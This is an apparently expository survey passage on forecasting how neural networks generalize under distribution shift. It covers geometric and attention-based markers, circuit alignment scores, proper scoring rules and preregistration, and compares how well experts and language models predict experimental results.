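One way to measure how well separated the clouds are is to project them onto a random space with fewer dimensions, as a lamp projects a solid object's shadow onto a wall. With too few dimensions, the shadows overlap. The critical dimension N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the shadows at least half the time. The lower it is, the easier the classes are to separate. It depends on three properties of the clouds:

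N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of clouds.

- D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies, counting only variation that matters for telling the classes apart.
- R, the effective radius, is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin.
- Ψ, the effective utility, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how efficiently the network has compressed the clouds. It is low if the network has squeezed them without making them much easier to separate, and approaches 0 if each cloud collapses to a point.

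All three give more weight to the points that determine where a boundary can go. Two clouds with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9 have a critical dimension of about 11. Halving D lowers it to about 5.6, and halving R instead lowers it to about 4.4.

Compressing the clouds therefore helps with the task the network was trained on, and earlier studies found that networks with more compact final layers tend to have higher ID accuracy. Chou and colleagues suspected that compression can go too far, because a network that only has to tell cats from dogs can discard details of fur that it would later need to tell breeds apart.

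### The search for a marker

To test this, they trained five architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each architecture with two versions of gradient descent, SGD and AdamW, combining four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. Every network correctly classified more than 99% of its training images and between 88% and 95% of its test images.

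The OOD task was CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes differ from the ten the networks were trained on. The networks had no outputs for the new classes, so the researchers froze each network, trained a new linear classifier on its features using labelled CIFAR-100 images, and measured that classifier's accuracy. "OOD performance" here means how useful a network's features are for unseen classes once someone supplies labels. By contrast, in most failures discussed so far, such as a missed cow on a beach, the labels stay the same and the network's existing answers become wrong.

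The table shows how each measure correlates with accuracy on CIFAR-100, based on a conference poster by Chou and colleagues. Each row compares networks with the same architecture and optimizer.

| Network | Optimizer | ID test accuracy | Effective dimension | Effective utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18 | AdamW | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| VGG-19 | SGD | −0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
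| VGG-19 | AdamW | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| MobileNet | SGD | −0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| MobileNet | AdamW | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | SGD | −0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | AdamW | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet-121 | SGD | −0.24 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet-121 | AdamW | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Networks with higher effective dimension and utility did better on the new classes in every row. This was also true for other sizes of ResNet and VGG, and when ImageNet replaced CIFAR-100 as the new task.

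ID accuracy was sometimes a strong signal. Among VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, it predicted the result almost perfectly, but in reverse, since the networks that did best on CIFAR-10 did worst on CIFAR-100. The direction changes from row to row, so a forecaster wouldn't know whether to prefer higher or lower accuracy.

A simpler measure, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which a cloud varies, including those that don't matter for the task. It did about as well as effective dimension in many settings, but its correlation fell to 0.24 for VGG-19 and 0.20 for EfficientNet-B0 when both were trained with AdamW.

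Networks with random, untrained weights also have a high effective dimension, but their features generalize poorly, so the marker is informative only among trained networks with similar ID accuracy. It also seems specific to new classes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which keep the same ten labels but add noise, fog or blockiness, ID test accuracy was the strongest predictor, and the link with compression did not hold. Accuracy is therefore the better first check for problems like fog on a camera.

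### Twenty architectures with two sets of weights each

Chou and colleagues then applied the markers to networks that other people had trained. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. For each architecture, the researchers predicted that the set with both higher effective dimension and higher utility would transfer better to nine other image collections, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made no prediction if either difference was within the measurement error. They again measured transfer by training a linear classifier on frozen features.

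Three architectures show how the predictions turned out:

| Network | Weights | Effective dimension | Utility | ImageNet | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet X (1.6GF) | Older | 11.35 | 0.935 | 77.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| | Newer | 9.19 | 0.908 | 79.7% | 40.5% | 23.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Older | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.5% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| | Newer | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.6% | 47.5% | 28.0% |
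| Vision transformer (H/14) | Older | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.7% | 85.5% | 46.9% |
| | Newer | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.6% | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The markers predicted correctly for the RegNet and the Wide ResNet but not for the transformer. Upgrading the RegNet to the supposedly better weights would have lowered its score on aircraft by 17 points.

The rule produced a result for 15 architectures and selected the older weights in 14 of them. The paper's overall score covers 14 of the 15 architectures, with 92 of 126 predictions (73%) correct. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy, as most people do, was correct only 37% of the time.

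This comparison overstates how well the markers predict. In the same 126 cases, always choosing the older weights would have been right 85 times, or 67%. The markers were right seven more times, all on the Wide ResNet, the only one of the 14 architectures for which they favoured the newer weights. Nobody would have known beforehand to choose the older weights every time, so the markers did provide useful information. But the test provides little evidence that they can be used to identify when the newer weights are better. The 126 predictions are also far from independent, because eight of the 14 architectures belong to the RegNet family.

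The choice of markers doesn't seem to matter much either. Other measures of compression, alone or in pairs, were right 62% to 76% of the time, and the researchers don't claim to have found the best one.

They compared weights only within the same architecture, and their figures show why the markers can't rank different architectures. MobileNet's older weights had the highest effective dimension, 13.07, and the L/16 vision transformer's newer weights had the lowest, 6.49. Yet the transformer's features gave 87% accuracy on cars, compared with 53% for MobileNet's.

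The result also depends on reading features from the last layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* finds that in pretrained vision transformers, a shift between the pretraining data and the new task is the main reason deeper layers give worse results, and that middle layers are often more useful. A network with an overcompressed last layer may therefore still contain the missing information in earlier layers. Further training can also recover it. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on the flower and car collections, the two sets ended up performing about equally well, although the older set sometimes learned faster at first.

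### Attention patterns that reveal a rule

The geometry of a network's features is weak evidence of which rule the network follows. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the rule from attention patterns. They trained 270 small transformers on the bracket task, where the rules Nested and Equal-Count disagree only on the out-of-distribution strings. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings.

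Li and colleagues call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, as at the third symbol of `())(`. The network gives its answer at the end of the string, so they examined how each attention head distributed its attention from there. They call a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separated violations from other positions, whether violations received more attention or less, on at least 80% of the in-distribution strings that contained both.

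Networks with at least one hierarchical head usually followed Nested on the OOD strings. This held among both two-layer and three-layer networks. One-layer networks had no such heads, and none learned Nested. Attention patterns also improved forecasts based on settings such as depth and weight decay.

A similar sign appeared among 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the right answer here because the same "does" is both the first auxiliary and the main one. The rules give different answers for "My unicorn that the dogs do follow does wait", where the first auxiliary is "do". Networks with a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary in training sentences tended to apply the main-clause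 rule, which is the correct one, to new sentences.

These heads can indicate which rule a network follows without helping to carry it out. Li and colleagues tested their role in the bracket networks by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. OOD accuracy fell, as expected, in networks with heads that consistently favoured violations. But most hierarchical heads favoured violations only if the string's last position was itself a violation. In networks with these heads, the same change improved OOD accuracy, so the heads were a sign that the network followed Nested even though they interfered with it. In the question-forming networks, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

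The intervention lowered accuracy on ID strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ID and OOD accuracy were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested the heads on ID data alone would probably have concluded that they hardly mattered.

One group of one-layer networks, trained without weight decay, followed neither rule and accepted any OOD string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this shortcut on ID strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. A forecaster who had listed only the two intended rules would not have predicted this behavior.

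### Comparing circuits

A circuit is the set of units and connections inside a network that produces a particular behaviour, such as recognising dogs. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, propose that a robust network should recognise dogs with much the same circuit in photographs as in cartoons, and with a different circuit from the one it uses for horses. Their Circuit Alignment Score is

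average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits,

where each comparison is between two kinds of training data. If a network's dog, horse and other circuits have an average similarity of 0.8 to themselves across photographs and cartoons, and 0.3 to one another, its score is 0.5.

They tested the score on 48 networks, which combined four architectures with four training objectives and three kinds of regularization. On PACS, for example, they trained the networks on three of its four styles and tested them on the fourth. Unlike the geometric test, this one keeps the labels the same. The table shows the rank correlation of several predictors with OOD accuracy on PACS and two other collections:

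| Predictor | Data from the new distribution | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| ID validation accuracy | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | None | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Agreement between networks | Unlabelled inputs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The score also ranked networks well when they shared an architecture or training objective, so its success wasn't only due to some architectures being better than others.

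However, this measure can only be computed properly with training data from several sources. The correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52 with a single source, which leaves nothing to compare. Many real datasets are not divided by source, or are divided in ways unrelated to the shift that will occur.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking by score converges to the true ranking by OOD accuracy as the number of sources grows. The proof assumes that a network with higher average accuracy across distributions always has a higher average score. This assumption already contains most of what a forecaster would want to know, and the support for it comes from the same experiments. The proof adds a bound on the error from sampling only a few sources.

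In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) use circuits in vision transformers to build two measures. They also use unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, so the measures aren't markers in the strict sense. Dependency Depth Bias compares how much a network relies on its deep and shallow layers, and is meant for choosing a model before deployment. The Circuit Shift Score measures how much a model's circuit changes between old and new inputs, and is meant for monitoring it after deployment. Peng, Ma and colleagues report that the two measures beat existing ones by an average of 13.4% and 34.1%, respectively.

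The gain over ID accuracy is much smaller for ranking models alone. *Inside-Out* reports supplementary results for 12 shifts between the styles in PACS. On average, the best version of Dependency Depth Bias had a rank correlation of 0.90 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.88 for ID accuracy. ID accuracy ranked the models better on two of the shifts, including cartoons to sketches. Dependency Depth Bias did have a more linear relationship with OOD accuracy, with an average R² of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for ID accuracy.

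ID accuracy was such a strong baseline here partly because the models varied so much in quality. On PACS, transformers trained from scratch had an average ID accuracy of 48%, while those pretrained on a large version of ImageNet averaged 97%. Almost any sensible measure can separate these two groups. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, all the networks scored between 88% and 95%, so accuracy was much less informative. How much a marker improves on ID accuracy therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers include.

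### Using a marker without a theory

The main argument for markers is that they are available now. Engineers cannot yet use theory to calculate from the training data how well a RegNet's features will transfer to aircraft, but an engineer choosing between two sets of weights can measure their effective dimension in an afternoon. Chou and colleagues used only 50 images from each of two classes at a time and repeated the measurement for 100 random samples. Markers may also help theorists find regularities that need explaining, as cholesterol did in medicine.

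The main argument against these markers is that a correlation found in one group of models may not hold in the next. Effective dimension worked for different training runs of one small network and for most pairs of ImageNet weights. It failed for the two largest vision transformers, where only 5 of 18 predictions were right, and it can't be used to compare different architectures. Without a theory, researchers can only find out whether a marker works for a new kind of model or shift by testing it on models whose OOD performance they already know. That requires the OOD data that markers were supposed to make unnecessary. Attention patterns have a similar problem, because Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of small networks to check the connection. They acknowledge that neither may be possible with large models.

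Markers also leave out much of what an engineer would want to know. An engineer can't convert an effective dimension of 9.2 into an error rate or use it to predict which inputs will fail. The circuit comparison is slightly more informative because it shows which classes have similar circuits. On PACS, it identified dogs and horses as likely to be confused, but it didn't identify which pictures of dogs the model was likely to mistake for horses.

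Training a network to change a marker may not improve its OOD accuracy. Chou and colleagues suggest that their results could inspire training methods that discourage excessive compression. Such methods might work, but the bracket networks give a reason for doubt. Most of their hierarchical heads predicted the right rule while making the network worse at following it, so a training method that encouraged those heads could have lowered OOD accuracy.

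## How advance predictions of failure can be tested

Chou and colleagues chose their markers using small networks before applying them to networks that other people had trained. This separation was sensible because a researcher can nearly always find some number that fits existing results. A test comparing a quantitative theory with ordinary reasoning about shortcuts needs the same separation, and it must give forecasters using either approach the same information and deadline. Researchers have tried most parts of such a test, though usually on questions other than distribution shift.

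### Setting up the contest

Suppose one team uses a theory to forecast how a network will fail on new data. The other team studies the same training data, names the shortcut it expects the network to learn, and works out how often that shortcut will fail on the new data. An organiser from neither team sets the rules.

The organiser first fixes what data the teams receive. If the theory needs unlabelled examples from the new distribution, the shortcut team gets them too. The theory team must also say in advance how it will measure every quantity in its formulas. In Li's two-feature model, for instance, the error of a classifier that follows the shortcut depends on ρ_test, so a team that could set ρ_test after seeing the results could match any error rate from 0% to 100%.

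The organiser then chooses shifts that neither team has seen, preferably by collecting new data. They have to name the datasets because, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, there is no universally robust way to tell when inputs count as out of distribution. They also have to define failure, for example as accuracy at least ten points below in-distribution accuracy. The definition has to account for randomness in training. The instructions in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tell a forecasting model to predict the median outcome of one specified run rather than an average over several.

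Both teams record their forecasts before anyone trains or tests a model, in a form that outsiders can check. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes a method that takes little effort. The researchers saved each prediction in a file and recorded the file's timestamp and hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They acknowledge that they kept these records locally, not in a public registry, and they list the predictions they computed only after the experiments.

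Four baselines make forecasts for the same tasks:

- **ID accuracy:** every model does as well on the new data as on the old.
- **Always fails:** every model fails on every shift.
- **Experts:** researchers forecast by whatever reasoning they like.
- **A language model:** it reads the same task descriptions as the experts.

Outperforming the shortcut team is not much of an achievement if the theory does worse than one of these. After scoring, the organiser publishes every forecast, including those that were wrong and any that could not be scored.

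### Matching the score to the forecast

An upper bound on error should be scored on coverage, the share of tasks on which the true error stays within the bound, and on tightness, the average distance between the bound and the true error. Both scores are needed because a vacuous bound, such as 100%, always has perfect coverage, while a bound of 1% looks tight but is usually false.

A single score can assess both the width of a forecast range and how far the outcome falls outside it. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, asked for ranges that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Their score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it, so lower is better. If a forecaster predicts an error rate of 20% to 30% and the result is 34%, the score is 10 + 10 · 4 = 50. A wider forecast of 15% to 40% would have scored 25, its width, because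 it contains the result.

Absolute error is enough to score a forecast that is a single number. If the true error rate is 30%, a forecast of 22% is off by 8 percentage points. The organiser can average these errors over all tasks and compare the result with each baseline's average.

Rank correlation suits rankings, but it ignores the size of the predicted values. A theory that predicts error rates of 1%, 2% and 3% for models whose true rates are 30%, 50% and 90% gets a perfect score. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) preferred R², which also reflects how much better one option is than another. However, they calculate it from a fitted line, so forecasts that are always half the true size can still score 1. They report the line's slope separately to reveal such errors, so testing predictions of how large a failure will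 be requires the slope as well as R².

Probabilities call for a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that failure has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 · 0.09 + 0.3 · 0.49 = 0.21, and claiming certainty gives 0.30, which is worse. Without the square, the expected scores would be 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for false certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

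### Eighteen out of twenty

Say the theory makes yes-or-no calls on 20 tasks and gets 18 right. If each call were a coin toss, the chance of getting at least 18 right would be

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

because there are 190 ways to get exactly two wrong, 20 ways to get one wrong and one way to get none wrong. If ten of the tasks fail and ten succeed, "always fails" gets only 10 right, and the theory has clearly done something that the baseline can't.

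But if models fail on 18 of the 20 tasks, predicting "always fails" also gets 18 right. The coin-toss calculation gives the same tiny probability as before, but a coin toss is the wrong baseline when most models are expected to fail. One remedy is to average the accuracy on failing tasks and the accuracy on succeeding tasks. "Always fails" then scores 50%, while a theory that is right about 17 of the 18 failures and one of the two successes scores 72%.

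The Brier score also needs a baseline for comparison. When 18 of 20 tasks fail, a forecaster who gives every task a 90% chance of failure scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual tasks. On the balanced set, the best such forecast is 50% for every task, which scores 0.25. A theory's Brier score of 0.10 would therefore be excellent on the balanced set but slightly worse than the baseline on the other set.

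The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 20 tasks are ten slight variations on each of two problems, the theory's correct predictions may amount to only two lucky guesses.

### Similar tasks with opposite predictions

A better test would use pairs of tasks like the two regular languages that differ only in the order of the letters in one block. A forecaster who judges by appearance, or by accuracy on short strings, will make the same prediction for both languages, so if a model fails on one and succeeds on the other, exactly one prediction will be wrong. Over ten such pairs, a forecaster who always predicts failure gets 10 of 20 right, and so does one who relies on in-distribution accuracy. A vague sense that some tasks are harder than others also helps little.

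Pairing halves the number of independent predictions, because a forecaster who knows that each pair contains one failure makes ten choices instead of 20. The chance of getting at least nine pairs right by guessing is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Pairing still seems worthwhile, because lucky guessing is not the most serious alternative explanation for a forecaster's success.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives another contrast of this kind. In each task, the model must decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. The theory implies that a particular attention layer can do this at any size for two-colouring (giving linked points different colours, using only two) and for 2-SAT (making at least one of two statements true in every constraint), but not for equations that specify whether a sum of three bits is odd or even. After training on problems with at most 32 variables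 for two-colouring and 16 for 2-SAT, the layer was right on every 500-variable test problem in three runs of each task, except for one 2-SAT problem in one run. On the equations, its answer didn't depend on whether a solution existed. The successes are more informative than the failure, because a proof had already ruled out success on the equations, whereas a layer that can represent a correct method won't necessarily learn it in training.

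Before anyone runs a model, an organiser can compare the two teams' recorded forecasts to find similar contrasts in photographs or text. Only tasks on which the forecasts differ can distinguish the teams, so it makes sense to spend most of the budget on those. The organiser still needs a random sample of the remaining tasks to estimate how often each team is right overall.

### How a test can mislead

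The methods that Yu and colleagues compared ranked models well on synthetic corruptions and poorly on demographic shifts, so a researcher who chooses the shift after seeing the results can largely determine whether a method appears to work. Choosing the question afterwards can have the same effect. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of how often people share posts on social media. Predicting whether a post would be shared at least ten times gave an accuracy close to 100%, while predicting the number of shares gave an R² of about 35%. Few posts reach ten shares, so predicting that a post won't is nearly always correct. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result as a success and omit the second.

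Tuning a method on the test benchmark can inflate its score. Suppose a researcher tests 100 versions of a method on the same 1,000 examples, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance alone typically moves each score by about 1.3 points. If the versions make their errors independently, the best one will score about 83% on the benchmark but only about 80% on fresh data.

**Test data in pretraining.** A large model may already have trained on the supposedly new images or questions, in which case there may be no distribution shift to make it fail. Similarly, a language model used to forecast a result may have read the paper that reports it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by using comparisons that included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, and by limiting the model's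 literature searches to earlier papers.

A theory that leaves many details open can match the results by chance. With ten yes-or-no details left open, it has 1,024 versions. If each version's predictions were independent coin tosses, the chance that at least one version would get 18 or more of 20 balanced predictions right would be about 19%, compared with 0.02% for a single version. The theory team can get this advantage without trying all 1,024 versions if it settles the details after seeing the results, for example by deciding in hindsight which of two rules was "simpler".

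Vagueness gives a forecaster similar freedom. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) rated 832 forecasts by how general they were. Later research matched 21% of the most specific group and 41% of the most general one. Likewise, "the model will struggle with unusual backgrounds" is more likely to be judged correct than "accuracy will fall to 60% on cows at the beach", so a contest that gave both the same credit would encourage vague forecasts.

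### Preregistration in machine learning

Preregistration means publishing hypotheses and a plan of analysis before running a study. It began with clinical trials. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) note that it is increasingly common in medicine and psychology but rarely discussed by researchers in language processing. They favour registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before there are any results. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues organised a workshop on preregistration, *The pre-registration experiment* (2020), at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues organised a second, *The pre-registration workshop* (2021), and argued that the field normally rewards only positive results.

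Hofman and colleagues designed a two-part form. Researchers complete the first part before training, stating the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They complete the second after choosing a final model but before testing it, reporting any changes of plan and whether they have already looked at the test data.

Six doctoral students tried the form in 90-minute sessions, using survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. The researchers then asked what the students would do if test accuracy were lower than expected. Three said they would go back to the test data in ways that could bias the result, even though they had just used a procedure meant to prevent this. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that good intentions don't reliably prevent such bias and that someone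 else should hold the test data.

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that researchers could register in advance how they will tune a model, rather than its final settings. This would address the common objection that computational research depends on trial and error, which nobody can plan in full. It would also work for forecasts of failure, since a theory can refer to "the network that this search selects" without specifying its learning rate.

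Some recent papers publish a full record of their predictions. *LawKAN* (2026), a study of network layers with mathematical laws built in, lists 130 entries:

| Result | Entries |
|---|---|
| Met the registered threshold or a registered alternative | 83 |
| Right direction, threshold missed | 14 |
| Refuted | 29 |
| Inconclusive, withdrawn or never triggered | 4 |

The researchers chose the thresholds and could have made them easy or hard to meet, so the 64% in the first row doesn't measure how good the theory is. The record is useful mainly because readers can see the 29 refutations and judge how bold the other predictions were.

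*Natural Ungrokking* adds a useful category, "unscoreable", and defines it before the experiments. A prediction is unscoreable when the measuring method fails its own checks or when a change to the training text damages unrelated abilities. The researchers discarded as unscoreable one prediction that would otherwise have counted as correct. They also recorded a prediction that missed its threshold by 0.008 as a failure. They mostly predicted correctly which rules a model would keep, but they could not predict how often a rule must appear in the text for the model to keep it.

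### How well do experts and language models forecast?

Beating weak baselines is little evidence for a theory, so the organiser needs to know how well the experts and the language model predict. Wen and colleagues asked 25 language-processing researchers to predict which of two research ideas had worked better in published experiments. A majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly worse than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and able to search the literature was right on 29, or 64.4%. With only 45 pairs, a guesser would do at least that well about 4% of the time, but the same system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on unpublished ideas.

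Models without the special training scored close to 50%. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but it may be better, because they asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored about 25%.

Newer models do better without special training, at least on another task. Bansal and colleagues had language models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to raise the score and half to lower it, and then ran them. This balance keeps a model from forecasting well by always predicting improvement. Five models predicted the new scores, and the analysis covers 269 of the changes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction 82% of the time, with an R² of 0.49. It underestimated large changes, predicting about 1.2 standard deviations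 for a real change of 2. Results also varied greatly by task. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so an average over a few tasks is a poor guide to accuracy on the next one.

Strong models can forecast worse than a trivial rule. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave language models the first part of a record of scores and asked them how it would continue. None did better across all sources than repeating the last value. On stretches where the score stayed flat, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an improvement 81% of the time and Claude Opus 5 85% of the time, compared with 25% for LC-PFN, a network built to extend such curves. *TasteVal* (2026) also compares forecasts with two naive rules, repeating the last score and repeating the best score so far. For distribution shift, the equivalent rule is to predict that accuracy won't change.

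Forecasters who are usually wrong can still be useful if they know when they are likely to be right. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicted the results of natural science experiments with about 20% accuracy, but they were right 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable. The language models showed no such pattern. But in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), the models were more accurate than the experts and were right more often when their confidence was high. A contest can test for this ability in both people and models by collecting probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

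### Does the explanation improve the forecast?

A theory might win a contest because its team has good intuition, with the theory contributing nothing. Ning and colleagues tested for this by holding the forecaster fixed and changing only the explanation. For each of 336 planned experiments, a language model forecast the result after reading one of the following:

1. A description of the experiment alone.
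2. The description and an explanation written for that experiment.
3. The description and an explanation written for a different experiment.

An explanation is useful for prediction if the second forecast is more accurate than the first. If the second forecast is also more accurate than the third, the improvement comes from the content of that explanation, not just from having an explanation.

The explanations made forecasts more consistent but had no confirmed benefit for accuracy. In 72 experiments on predicting whether chemicals are toxic, the average forecast error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the matching explanation and 0.0202 with the borrowed one. The borrowed explanations came from near-copies of the same experiment, so it is less surprising that they did about as well as the matching ones, but this doesn't explain why neither kind helped. Both kinds reduced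 the difference between two attempts at the same forecast by about 60%.

The forecasts were also overconfident. In another 144 experiments, ranges that should have contained 80% of the outcomes contained about half, whether or not the forecaster had an explanation. However, the test can detect a useful explanation. When the researchers supplied a mechanism they knew to be correct, the forecaster's average error fell by 2.6 percentage points.

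Nobody has yet applied this design to shortcut explanations, but it would suit them well. A forecaster could predict a cow classifier's accuracy on photos of cows on beaches after being given no explanation, the explanation "the network relies on grass", or a shortcut explanation borrowed from a different classifier. In the closest existing test, by Hunter and colleagues, assuming a theory of how traits spread didn't clearly improve Claude's forecasts.

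### Scientific tests for deep learning theory

The largest contest so far was on predicting the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new ID data and its error on the training data. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited researchers to submit code that takes a trained network and its training data and returns a number that should be larger for networks with larger gaps. Entrants could develop their code on two public sets of networks and check it on two more through a leaderboard. The organisers then ran the final code on four hidden sets, including networks that classified flowers, pets and clothing.

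The score measured how much the code's ordering of two networks revealed about their true ordering when settings such as depth and learning rate were already known, so a measure could not win just by detecting that a network was deep. According to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), the best-performing method combined a network's accuracy on blended training images with a measure of how tightly its internal features cluster. This method is closer to a marker than a theory, so the contest rewarded successful forecasts without requiring an explanation of why they worked.

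Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging scores over many settings, because a good average can hide a setting in which a theory is always wrong. They judged each measure by its worst setting. Using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments on two image collections, they tested how well 24 measures predicted which network in each pair would have the larger generalization gap. No measure did better than chance by this standard, and each one always predicted the wrong direction under some change to the training setup. Most reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but nearly all failed to predict the effects of changes in network width and depth.

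Judging a theory by its worst setting is severe, but it is appropriate if engineers would rely on the theory for safety. The test is fairer if theorists can state the theory's limits beforehand. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have limited scope, and one of Simon and colleagues' seven requirements for learning mechanics is that it be "humble", meaning explicit about what it cannot describe. In a contest, the theory team could decline to forecast some tasks, as long as it did so before the deadline and the organiser published how many it declined.

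Theorists disagree about other requirements. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) also lists seven, including that a theory predict the effects of architecture and training method and that its predictions be rigorous. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate average-case numbers to rigorous bounds. They call predicting the exponents of scaling laws from first principles a decisive test for any theory of those laws. Contest organizers don't have to settle this disagreement, because they can score proved bounds by coverage and tightness, and approximate formulas by absolute error.

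Both large studies tested networks on data like their training data. Extending the competition's format to distribution shift would mostly require hidden test distributions alongside the hidden networks. The organizers would have to choose these distributions with much more care, because the possible shifts are unlimited, while ordinary test data has only one distribution to draw from.
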